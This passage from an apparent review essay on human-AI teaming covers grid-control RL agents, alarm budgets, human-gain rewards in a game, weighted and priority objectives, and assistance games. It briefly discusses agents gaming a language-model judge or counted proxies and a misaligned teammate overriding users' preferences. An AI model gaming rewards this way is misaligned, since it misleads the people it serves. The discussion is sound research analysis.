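The rules helped on every grid, although the agents that used them had fewer practice steps in the same computing time. The recovery rule worked best on the larger grids. It should also suit operators, because it lets them face each new problem from a layout they know. Even the best of these agents kept the largest grid running for only about eight days of the month.

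Turning safety limits into constraints worked much worse. Marchesini and colleagues trained another version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for breaking the limits. The resulting agent failed to control even the grid with 14 substations, and its overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without the constraints. This is one algorithm on one small grid, so it is weak evidence about constraints in general. But designers can't assume that an agent will respect a limit just because its training penalised violations.

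The contest winners also relied heavily on rules. Since the first contest, successful agents have stepped in only when a line comes close to its limit, and many simulate several actions before choosing one. In 2022 the second-place team used exhaustive search after failing to do better with reinforcement learning, and the third-place agent used no learning. A 2021 agent described by van der Sar and colleagues is more encouraging for operators because its set of actions is small enough for a person to learn. By switching at only three substations, it kept a 14-substation grid running in 96.5% of week-long scenarios.

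An agent that scores well in these simulators is still not ready for control-room use. The basic contest rules require only that the grid works in its present state, and the opponent tests the agent with a few surprise outages. Real operators must be ready for the loss of any element. Grid2Op also disconnects a line automatically after a period of overload, while real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating. The simulated demand is realistic but synthetic. Real transmission grids can also have thousands of nodes.

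### Replacing the coordinator with a person

One way to manage so many possible actions is to divide the grid among several agents. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which regional agents each propose an action and a coordinating agent that sees the whole grid picks one. The reward grows with the spare capacity on the lines. On simulated grids with 5 and 14 nodes, the best versions of the system learned faster and performed better than earlier methods. A coordinator that followed fixed rules was good enough on the smaller grid, but a learned coordinator did better on the larger one.

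De Mol and colleagues also removed every action that would leave the grid open to an automatic blackout after a single failure. On the larger grid, this cut the number of actions from 178 to 73 and the number of possible layouts from about 390 billion to about 330,000. The agent can't trade this limit away, as it could a penalty. However, the limit enforces only part of the N−1 rule, because the remaining lines may still be overloaded after a failure.

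An operator couldn't replace the coordinator without changes to the regional agents. The coordinator can compare proposals every five minutes without needing an explanation, and designers can retrain it until it suits the regional agents. An operator may need half an hour to study a serious problem, and in that time the grid advances six steps. She may also have information that the agents lack, such as that a repair crew is about to start work at a substation. To be useful to her, the regional agents would have to propose actions earlier and less often, but their training encourages neither.

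*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a simpler way to include an operator. An agent trained to run a grid alone recommends actions and projects their effects, and the operator makes the final decision. However, the agent's training did not require that anyone understand the actions it chose.

### Warnings within a limited attention budget

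The 2021 contest gave agents a way to ask for help. As Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, explain, an agent could raise an alarm when it was likely to lose control, and had to name one of three regions where it expected the trouble. Each alarm used up part of an attention budget, which stood in for how much attention the operator had to spare:

- after a step with an alarm, the new budget is the old budget − 1;
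- after a step without one, the new budget is the old budget + μ, up to a maximum of 3.

The amount μ adds up to 1.5 per day. An agent can therefore send three alarms in a row, but only about 1.5 a day in the long run.

An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. A later alarm gives an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one is too vague to help. A perfectly timed alarm earned 100 points, or 67 if it named the wrong region. A blackout without a valid alarm lost 200 points, and a run without a blackout earned the full 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

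The two best agents each got through 16 of 24 simulated weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts, so an operator relying on it would have had no useful warning of the other three. The runner-up gave a valid alarm before 4 of its 8. The published scores fit a squared penalty for bad timing better than the linear one in the paper's formula. If the penalty was squared, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the right region. In one scenario, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and had no alarm budget left to send another.

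Marot and colleagues also found that a capable agent's failures are harder to warn of. They attached the same simple alarm rule to an agent that never acts and to one that searches for good actions. Both agents failed in all 24 test scenarios. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of them for the passive agent but only 10 for the active one, and an improved rule raised these numbers to 21 and 13. A passive agent fails for obvious reasons, such as a broken line with an overloaded neighbour. An active agent fixes many such problems itself, and its remaining failures are harder to predict. An operator working with a good agent may therefore have to take over only rarely, but at short notice, in the most difficult situations, and when she is out of practice.

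No operator received these alarms. The contest represented the operator only by the budget, and the designers chose the budget's size and the ideal warning time of 35 minutes. A false alarm also uses as much of the budget as one that prevents a blackout, whereas a real operator would probably soon ignore an agent that was often wrong. The contest shows that designers can train agents to give warnings and score them on it, but not that people would respond in time.

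### A planning tool in a real control room

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has given its operators a planning tool that suggests ways to switch the grid on the following day (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. Viebahn works at TenneT and contributed to both papers, so neither is an independent assessment.

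GridOptions calculates the power flows for a very large number of layouts and then searches for good sequences of them, without using a learned agent. Its developers mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed this up. The first version covers nine substations in a part of the grid that is short of capacity.

Two of the tool's five objectives concern the load on the lines, in normal operation and after a failure. The other three keep plans simple: few changes of layout during the day, few switches per change, and few departures from the standard layout. The tool searches with many different weightings of these objectives and shows operators plans that strike different balances. In the example of the three lines, the operator would not have to accept or reject the agent's six-step plan, because she could compare it with simpler plans. (The first version only handles switching,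 so redispatch would still be up to her.)

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10–20%. In one case, switching two substations in the morning removed nearly all the overloads forecast for the day. These results come from calculations and don't measure how much operators have gained from using the plans. Viebahn and colleagues left a fuller analysis of many congested days to a separate article.

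The developers found that operators could not absorb a new set of plans every day. The search produces about 20 to 30 plans for each day, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it. The calculations also took too long. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist of plans that operators know, even though it may not include the best plan for a given day. The tool recalculates daily how the listed plans would perform, and the developers update the list about once a month after reviewing new plans with the operators.

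Other research on real grids also treats simplicity as a goal. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) includes the number of switching actions among four objectives drawn from real operators' criteria. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026) uses interviews with European grid companies to compile the constraints a practical switching plan must satisfy. It argues that neglecting such constraints is one reason grid companies have been slow to adopt these methods.

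Operators are also better at adjusting the grid's layout than comparisons with an unmanaged grid suggest. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* applied an optimiser to real planning data. In its examples, changing the layout could improve the objective by up to 50.7%, but existing day-ahead practice already achieved about 70% of that. A better tool could therefore add about 15 percentage points, or possibly less, because the optimiser considered only some of the practical constraints. That gain may not be worthwhile if it depends on plans that operators can't easily check.

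Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three ways to share control. A person can decide and act with the help of AI, the person and the AI can both decide and act, or the AI can carry out whole functions that the person directs. They put GridOptions in the first category, full human control, and want it shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before TenneT gives it a larger role. It doesn't yet show operators how uncertain its results are. They also suggest letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, which would keep operators in practice and show them when their own plan is better. The framework is a proposal, and they applied it to GridOptions on paper rather than testing it with operators.

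### Teaming with a simulated operator

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, July 2026) reports excellent results from teamwork between an agent and a program meant to emulate a human operator. The agent learns to keep the voltage in a local network within 5% of its normal value by controlling batteries and capacitor banks, which help to raise the voltage. During training, a simulator predicts the effect of each action before the agent carries it out. If a voltage would leave the permitted range, the operator program looks for a correction. It first tries switching a capacitor bank, then adjusts the batteries if that isn't enough.

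The agent learns to imitate the corrections because its training minimises

ordinary loss + ω × (agent's action − corrected action)²,

in which ω sets how strongly the corrections count. The training method also gives each rejected action a lower reward than its replacement. Akter and Nazaripouya then turned the corrections off and tested the agent on 50 simulated days in a network with 13 nodes.

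| Training method | Voltage readings outside the limits | Power lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 2.82% | 11.0 kW |
| SAC, another standard algorithm | 0.49% | 5.0 kW |
| SAC with a voltage constraint | 0.41% | 5.4 kW |
| Simpler rule-based corrections | 0.36% | 5.6 kW |
| Akter and Nazaripouya's method | 0% | 4.4 kW |

The agent had evidently learned from the corrections, since it stayed within the limits without them. But an agent that broke the limits on one day in 100 would still have about a 61% chance of going 50 days without a violation, so the result doesn't establish that the agent is safe. The test also used a single random seed, and another might have given somewhat different figures.

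The study reports no human participants. Its simulated operator checks every action, responds at once and uses the simulator to calculate how a small change in a battery's output would affect each voltage. A real operator couldn't do this for every action, and might correct an action for reasons unrelated to voltage, such as sparing an ageing battery. She would also make mistakes, which an agent trained this way would learn to copy. The study is good evidence that an automatic teacher can make training safer, but we learn little from it about how an agent and an operator would work together.

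### When the agent can turn down the demand

Agents in the grid contests can't reduce the load on a line by giving households less power, because Grid2Op sets the demand and ends the run if any consumer is cut off. Utilities can do this through demand response programmes, in which customers let them turn down appliances when power is short.

A case from Colorado shows what can go wrong, though no learned agent was reported to be involved. On 30 August 2022, a hot day, the utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 customers out of their smart thermostats for several hours, according to the television station Denver7. The customers had joined a voluntary programme in return for bill credits. Normally they could override the utility's settings, but Xcel declared an energy emergency that day and they couldn't. Some found their homes getting very hot.

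The customers had agreed to take part, but agreeing in advance is different from being able to refuse on the day. A person who signs up in spring doesn't know that she will be at home with a fever on the hottest afternoon of August. The utility had a serious reason to take away the override, since a power shortage can cause blackouts that leave everyone without air conditioning, but it did so when customers were most likely to need it.

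A learned controller could reduce the discomfort by choosing which homes to turn down and for how long. If the air conditioning is off for t hours, the temperature indoors is roughly

T = T_out − (T_out − T_start) × e^(−t/τ),

where τ measures how slowly the home heats up. With 36 °C outside and 24 °C indoors at the start, two homes might compare like this:

| Home | After 30 minutes | After 2 hours |
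| --- | --- | --- |
| Well insulated (τ = 10 hours) | 24.6 °C | 26.2 °C |
| Poorly insulated (τ = 4 hours) | 25.4 °C | 28.7 °C |

The same two-hour instruction is a small nuisance in a well-insulated home and a possible health risk in a poorly insulated one. If 90% of the homes are well insulated, the average temperature reaches only 26.4 °C, so a controller judged by average comfort would score well despite that risk. It could do better by turning off four groups of homes in turn, for half an hour each, though it would need four times as many homes to save the same amount of power at any moment.

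Researchers can train such controllers in simulators such as CityLearn, a 2020 simulator for demand response and urban energy management. Marchesini and colleagues list it among several earlier environments for power systems, which they say often involve small or simplified problems. A simulator for controllers that will work with real households also has to represent residents' refusals. Simulated residents override a thermostat only if a designer has programmed them to, and an agent trained without refusals may overestimate its savings.

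Real opt-outs are useful evidence of what people want, but an agent can easily misread them. If it learns to turn down the air conditioning in homes that never opt out, it will pick people who don't mind the heat, but also people who don't know how to use the thermostat or can't afford to lose the credit. Locking thermostats on the hottest days makes the data worse because no refusals are recorded then, so an agent trained on those records could predict the fewest objections when people are most uncomfortable.

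The programme can still work if people are allowed to refuse, because a utility can plan for refusals. If it needs to save 20 MW and each home saves 1 kW, it needs 20,000 homes. If one household in five opts out on a hot day, it has to enrol 25,000. The utility has to pay credits to the extra 5,000 households, and it still needs a reserve for days when more people refuse than expected. In return, people who are ill or have a baby at home can keep their air conditioning on.

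## Can human goals be written into the agent's objective?

A team metric that ignores people has an obvious repair, which is to add their goals to the agent's objective. The agent then learns to maximise

J = V + α × V_H,

where V is the total task reward the team can expect, V_H is the total human reward the person can expect, and α is the weight, called w in the earlier example of taking over or sharing. The agent in that example knew what each option was worth to its partner, but a learning agent has to find out from experience which of its actions help. A simple sum of the two rewards can mislead it.

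### Credit for what the person did anyway

Suppose a skilled player wins a fight by herself while the agent stands next to her. Her reward goes up, and because the agent's objective includes that reward, training makes the agent more likely to stand next to her again. Gao and colleagues describe this as a problem of assigning credit between human and agent.

Researchers tried adding human rewards to an agent's task rewards in Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They started with Wukong, an agent that plays at the level of the top 1% of players, and trained it further with both kinds of reward. In simulated games, where a program imitating human play took the person's place, this naive version followed its partner around for the whole game. It won so few games that the researchers left it out of their tests with people.

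Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, gives the agent credit only for what it adds. It begins with a baseline. The original agent plays many games with the human model, without learning, while a network learns to predict how much human reward the partner will go on to earn from any situation. The agent then starts to learn again, and the gain from an action is

Δ(s, a) = E[G_H | s, a] − V_H⁰(s).

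Here s is the state of the game, a is the agent's action, and G_H is the human reward that the partner earns from then on. E[G_H | s, a] is the average of G_H when the agent takes action a in state s, and V_H⁰(s) is the baseline, meaning what the partner would expect to earn with the original agent. Another network estimates Δ̂(s), the average gain of those actions in state s that have a positive gain. Training makes each action more or less likely according to

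A(s, a) + α × (Δ(s, a) − Δ̂(s)),

where A(s, a) measures how much better the action is for the task than the agent's usual play in that state.

In an example with made-up numbers, the partner would earn 6 points with the original agent. The agent tries its two helpful actions equally often, so the average positive gain is 2.

| Agent's action | Partner's human reward | Gain | Gain minus average positive gain |
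| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protects her in a fight | 9 | +3 | +1 |
| Leaves a valuable monster for her | 7 | +1 | −1 |
| Walks beside her without helping | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Takes the monster itself | 4 | −2 | −4 |

If the agent got credit for the partner's whole reward, it would earn 4 points even for taking her monster. With the gain, only protecting her scores above zero, because an action must help her more than helpful actions usually do. Gao and colleagues set α to 2. They also had the agent play half of its training games in agent-only teams, so that it would keep its ability to win.

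The formula doesn't fully explain why this worked so much better. In a method of this kind, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes this point about teams of software agents, where each agent's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the team would get without that agent. The subtraction mainly reduces noise, so a lucky game counts for less. The naive agent's training also subtracted a baseline, which was what the partner could expect with the agent as it currently was.

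A badly chosen weight can't be the whole explanation either. Both agents trained with the same weight and the same human rewards, yet the gain-based agent won more games and helped its partner more on most of the goals. The naive agent had therefore learned badly, not just given up wins to help its partner more.

The choice of baseline also determines what counts as help. Designers can rerun a team of software agents without one of its members, but they can't have a person repeat the same session without the agent. Gao and colleagues compare the new agent with the old one, so if the old one kept taking the person's monsters, taking fewer would count as a gain. Suppose an engineer would score 8 working alone, 5 with the old agent and 6 with the new one. This comparison gives her a gain of 1, although she would score higher without either agent.

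### Thirty players and 600 matches

To choose the human goals, Gao and colleagues asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. Each player could vote for up to five goals and add their own. A high MVP score (the game's rating of a player's performance) got more votes than winning. The other most popular goals were taking part in team fights, highlights such as killing two opponents in quick succession, and collecting resources.

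Half of the players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, either Wukong or the gain-based version, without knowing which. After every match they rated the agents from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect).

| Average result | Top 1% with Wukong | Top 1% with gain-based agent | Top 30% with Wukong | Top 30% with gain-based agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
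| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating of the gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall rating of the agents | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

With the gain-based agent, the weaker players did better on all four goals than the stronger players did with Wukong. On both rating scales, a 3 meant about as good as playing with human teammates. The weaker players therefore rated Wukong below human teammates and the gain-based agent above them, even though they lost more often with the gain-based agent.

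The experiment is too small to show how much the extra help lowered the win rate. If the players split their matches evenly between the agents, each percentage in the first row comes from 150 matches, and the differences are 8 wins for the stronger players and 6 for the weaker ones. Across both groups, the win rate fell by 4.7 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from a 3-point rise to a fall of nearly 13 points. Some decline is still likely, because the win rate also fell slightly in simulation, where each agent played 10,000 games.

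The evidence that players preferred the gain-based agent is stronger, since the differences in ratings are several times the stated margins of error. But those margins treat every match as independent, which overstates the sample size because only 30 people played. The consent form also told players that the agents would help them achieve their individual goals, which may have encouraged them to judge the agents by how much they helped. Gao and colleagues work for Tencent, which makes the game.

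The experiment is good evidence that players will accept somewhat fewer wins for a better game when little depends on winning. They earned $5 a match and another $2 for a win, so a drop of about 5 percentage points in their win rate cost them roughly ten cents a match. Each player was also the only human on the team, and no other person lost because of the help they got.

### Rewarding the agent's manner

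*CollabBench* (2026) applies a weighted objective to agents built on language models. A small model learned to do household tasks and cook in simulated worlds, with partners played by a larger language model. These simulated partners had different personalities, such as anxious players who hesitate and send many messages. The agent's training combined two signals:

advantage for the whole game + ω × advantage for the single step.

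The advantage for the whole game depends on how efficiently the team finished. The advantage for a step depends on a bonus for sending a message, a check that the output is valid, and a language model's rating of how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent was. The weight ω serves the same purpose as α.

When the researchers removed the ratings and the message bonus from training, the agent still became much more efficient, but it gradually stopped communicating and played as if it were alone. They then had 15 people do one of three household tasks with the untrained model, the fully trained agent and the agent trained for efficiency alone. Both trained agents finished in significantly fewer steps than the untrained model. People rated the fully trained agent higher on all three qualities and described the one trained for efficiency alone as efficient but cold. In this small study,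 including the ratings and message bonus in training seems to have reduced the agent's efficiency little or not at all.

This approach largely avoids undeserved credit, because the judge rates what the agent did and not what its partner achieved. But the agent learns to get high ratings from the judge, which is not the same as helping the partner. The agent receives the message bonus for any message, useful or not, and *CollabBench* relies on the judge's ratings to discourage empty chatter. The paper reports that language models in these games can still send template-like messages with little information, and that people found the trained agent's communication and empathy imperfect.

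### A weight, a minimum or a priority order

Goals can be combined in ways other than a weighted sum. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) divide a team's reward into constraints, task reward and human preferences, and note that combining several rewards isn't straightforward.

A designer can instead set a minimum for the person:

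maximise V, subject to V_H ≥ m.

This is a form of the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises its reward while keeping one or more expected costs below fixed limits. A strict priority order goes further by having the agent do as well as it can on the most important goal and consider the next goal only to choose among options that tie on the first.

In this invented example, an agent can play four roles during a control-room engineer's shift. Her human reward reflects how much practice she gets and how well she understands the state of the grid.

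| Agent's role | Team metric | Human reward | Sum with α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does all the switching | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| Leaves her the routine switching | 9 | 5 | 11.5 |
| Makes proposals and leaves the switching to her | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Only answers her questions | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |

An agent that maximises the team metric does all the switching. With a weight of 0.5, it leaves the engineer the routine work. If the designer requires a human reward of at least 6, two options qualify, and the agent makes proposals because that option is better for the team. If the engineer's goals have strict priority, the agent only answers questions.

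If doing all the switching became worth 12 team points, its sum would rise to 13 and the weighted agent would take over the switching again, while the other two rules would give the same answers as before. So a weight stops protecting the engineer once the team gains enough from overriding her interests. A minimum still protects her, but the agent ignores anything she gains above it. It would choose an option worth 7.1 to the team and 6 to her over one worth 7 and 8. The priority order has the opposite fault, since it gives up 4 team points to gain her one.

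A minimum can also be impossible to meet. On a stormy night, there may be no option that gives the engineer 6 points, so the designer must decide beforehand what the agent does then. The standard constrained process also applies the minimum to an average. An agent that gives her 10 points on half of her shifts and 2 on the other half meets a minimum of 6, even though the 2-point shifts are as bad as they would be with no minimum.

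### Ranking moral norms

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, turn priority orders into something an agent can learn from. They rank moral norms in what they call a morality chain and score the agent from 0 to 1 on each. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and every norm above it has the weight

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β,

where β is the smallest difference in a score that should matter. With two norms and β = 0.01, the higher one gets a weight of (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200. An improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm then adds 2 points, more than the lower norm can ever add.

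In one of their scenarios, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A robot can do nothing, divert the trolley towards three others, or push one bystander onto the track, which saves the five. If the top norm forbids causing harm by direct physical action, the robot should divert the trolley, which kills three people. If the top norm is to minimise deaths, it should push the bystander. People have to choose the ranking of norms that the method enforces.

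Even a weight of 200 doesn't make the priority absolute. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of pushing someone loses 0.2 points on the higher norm. If it also saves two of the five people, it gains 0.4 on the lower one, so the agent should accept it. This flexibility is useful because a robot that refused any risk of harm could hardly move. But β then determines how much risk to one person is acceptable for the sake of others. Rosen and colleagues also point out that a strict order can't represent dilemmas in which two norms are equally strong.

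In their tests, which covered 14 combinations of a trolley scenario and a moral ranking, the agent with a simple weighted penalty always had the best moral score, ahead of the algorithms designed for constraints. Constrained policy optimisation came second in most. Another constraint method, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts its penalty during training, and it scored below an agent that acted at random in 13 of the 14. Random movement probably scores fairly well in some scenarios because it rarely pushes anyone. A similar adjustable penalty had failed on the small power grid described earlier. However, the winning agent had the advantage of rewards that experts had shaped for the purpose. The results therefore favour careful tuning over these particular constraint algorithms, but they don't show that a weight is the better way to express a moral requirement.

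Rosen (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains*, plans to extend the idea to teams. A team morality chain would rank norms for what the team does together and put the task reward last. Robots at a disaster site, for example, would put out fires and evacuate the injured only in ways that respect norms such as never harming a human. Rosen wants to calculate how large the weights must be to guarantee this order. In the control-room example, any weight above 4 would make the agent choose as if the engineer's goals had strict priority.

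This doctoral project is still in progress and has no results for teams yet. It also assumes that the designer trains all the team's members together. If a person is on the team, the team's behaviour depends partly on her, so the agent can't guarantee that the team will follow a norm.

An agent can, however, reliably follow a rule about its own actions. The Omit agent of Mayer and colleagues, for example, left alone the targets its partner was about to catch. Its designers didn't need to measure the partner's enjoyment or decide what it was worth in points. But such a rule protects only the interests its designers thought of.

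### Who chooses the numbers

Gao and colleagues chose the weight of 2 themselves, after simulated games in which it greatly improved the human goals and reduced wins only slightly. Much larger weights lowered the win rate so far that the partner's MVP score fell too, so putting too much weight on a person's goals can make them harder to achieve. The players had said which goals they cared about, but nobody asked them how many wins they would give up for those goals.

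The weight α also means little without the list of rewards it multiplies. In Honor of Kings, the partner earned 2 points for a highlight and 1 for picking up a health item, and doubling all the rewards on the list would have the same effect as doubling α. If a company publishes the weight but not the list, readers can therefore learn almost nothing about how much its agent values human goals.

Gao and colleagues tested a setting that would be easier for a player to understand. The agent helps its partner only when its estimate of the team's prospects is above a threshold, and otherwise concentrates on winning. In simulation, a higher threshold led to more wins and less help. They suggest setting it according to human preference, and a player could do this with a slider. That works if she is the only person affected. With four human teammates, her extra highlights might cost them the match.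 (How to weigh several people's interests is a separate problem.)

### Goals that are hard to count

All four goals in Honor of Kings could be counted, but even there the counts are only proxies. An agent could raise the number of highlights by weakening opponents and leaving the final blow to its partner, whether or not she enjoys getting kills that way.

Other goals are not reflected in the score. Bhambri and colleagues had 20 people prepare soup with an agent. When people followed a fixed plan, all of them completed the task. When they had to adapt to the agent as they went along, they took significantly longer over each action and reported more frustration and mental effort. An objective that counts only finished soups and the person's share of the work would leave out this burden.

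*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) looks for measures that can predict people's opinions of AI teammates without any people present. It measures how agents behave when they play with one another, then has people play with some of them and checks which measurements match the people's opinions. A measure that matches well could stand in for those opinions as a training reward. But it may stop predicting them once designers train new agents to maximise it, so designers would need to keep asking people as the agents change. An agent might also learn what its partner wants while they work together, which would reduce the need to list every goal in advance.

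Designers also have to decide which of a person's goals the objective should include. Gao and colleagues warn that an agent trained to serve harmful goals can do harm. For example, a driver may want to frighten slower drivers out of his way, and a courteous planner should give that goal zero weight.

### Why a grid differs from a game

The players who won less often with the gain-based agent were also the ones who enjoyed its help. On a power grid, an engineer might enjoy her work more with such an agent, but the people who lose power are mostly elsewhere and have no say in its settings. If success meant getting through a week without a blackout, a drop of 4.7 percentage points in the success rate would cause about two and a half more blackouts a year, which no engineer's job satisfaction could justify.

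Helping the operator doesn't always reduce reliability, though. Because her skills can fade without practice, as argued earlier, designers should count the value of that practice in the team metric, whatever weight they give to her wishes.

For her remaining wishes, it is sensible to first make the grid's safety limits fixed constraints, then guarantee the operator some minimum, such as enough time to check a proposal, and use weights only for what is left. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which trains agents to steer teams that include several people, recommends a similar mixture. It warns that a poorly aligned teammate could pursue the task reward at the expense of users' preferences, and calls for safety constraints, expert oversight and data on human preferences before anyone deploys such agents.

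The threshold from Honor of Kings could also be useful in a control room. The agent could leave the switching to the engineer when the lines have plenty of spare capacity, even if she is slower, and put reliability first when capacity is short. But she would then practise only on easy days, so she would need a simulator, where mistakes don't cut off anyone's power, to prepare for the hard days when the agent is most likely to fail.

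## Can an agent learn what its partner wants while they work together?

A designer who writes human goals into an objective has to know them before the work starts. Gao and colleagues could ask players what they wanted from a match, but an engineer may not know what she wants from a grid agent until she has worked with one. The agent could instead start out unsure of her goals and learn them from what she does. Researchers have made this work in a building game where the person's goal stays fixed. It is harder when the person's goals change during the work, especially if the agent changes them.

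### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a formal model of such an agent, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and see each other's actions. Both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ is a hidden parameter that describes what the person wants. For example, θ might be how much she values speed compared with safety. She knows θ. The robot starts with only a prior, which is a probability for each value θ might have, and θ stays the same throughout.

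In a joint policy for this game, the person's rule for choosing actions can use θ and everything that has happened so far, while the robot's can use only the latter. The best joint policy earns the most reward on average over the possible values of θ. Because the robot shares the person's reward, it gains by learning what she wants and she gains by teaching it, so the designer doesn't have to reward learning or teaching separately.

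Learning what a partner wants differs from copying a demonstrator. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot infers a reward from a person's behaviour and may then adopt it as its own. But a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should want her to have coffee, rather than want coffee itself. The method also assumes that she acts as if she were alone, making coffee efficiently without stopping to show the robot where the spare beans are.

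Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with office supplies. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so on her own she would make two staples. If she did, the robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

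In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. A person who wants to teach the robot therefore makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and 51/92 (about 0.55). A person who acts as if alone does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. At any other value, the robot can't tell that person's slight preference from a strong one.

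Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, which taught the robot little about other places. The robot performed significantly better after demonstrations chosen to be informative. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people teach well.

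### From a game to a planning problem

A Dec-POMDP is hard to solve because each team member has private observations that the others must reason about. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this lets a single imaginary coordinator find the best joint policy. The coordinator sees only what both players can see, so θ is hidden from it, and it gives each player a rule to follow. This turns the game into a POMDP, which is a Dec-POMDP with a single decision-maker. The robot needs to track only the current state of the world and its belief, which is the probability it gives to each possible θ.

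The coordinator is a mathematical device. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the joint policy. In practice, designers usually assume a fixed human model and look for the robot's best response to it, which again means solving a POMDP. The robot's success then depends on the human model.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game that a person and an assistant repeat many times, with both learning as they play. They give efficient learning rules for both players. Over many rounds, players following these rules earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint policy would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This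 limit describes the worst case, and many real tasks may be easier. The guarantee requires the person to follow the learning rule too, and the assistant to see the reward after every round.

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, report that a navigation team succeeded in 85.5% of attempts when both partners adapted, compared with 70.3% when only the AI did. However, a program played the human partner, and its training penalized it for drifting too far from its original habits. Designers can't impose that penalty on a real person.

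### How a belief about someone's wishes changes

Suppose that a control-room engineer either wants to do the routine switching herself, to stay in practice, or wants it done quickly by whoever is free. The agent thinks each is 50% likely. Its human model gives her a probability of 0.8 of reaching for the controls if she wants practice, and 0.2 if she wants speed. She reaches for the controls. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants practice is now

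(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.

Each time she does this, the odds in favour of practice quadruple, so a second time raises the probability to about 94%. When she leaves the controls alone, the odds are divided by 4. An agent that tracks its uncertainty this way can judge when a question is worth asking. It also has some reason to let a person switch it off, which researchers study in the off-switch game.

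Now suppose the agent's model of the human is wrong. A company rule makes engineers do most switching by hand, so she reaches for the controls 80% of the time whatever she wants. Her actions are then no evidence of her preference, and the agent should stay at 50%. But over ten occasions it sees her take the controls about eight times and leave them twice. It multiplies the odds by 4 eight times and divides them by 4 twice, which gives 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. It is now 99.98% sure that she wants practice, even if she would gladly hand over the work, and more observations will tend to make it surer.

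*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's update depends on the whole policy it assumes the person is following, as well as on the action it sees. The office supplies example shows how easily a robot can go wrong by assuming the wrong policy. If θ is 0.49 and the person acts as if alone, she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to be teaching concludes that θ is below 0.45. It then gives the true value zero probability, and no later evidence can change that.

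An agent that assumes people are perfectly rational can learn their preferences badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational their robot assumed its simulated demonstrator to be. The robot did best when it assumed she would choose well but make some mistakes. It learned nothing from her actions when it assumed they were random, and it learned badly when it assumed they were perfect, because many different preferences lead to the same perfect path.

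### An assistant that builds houses

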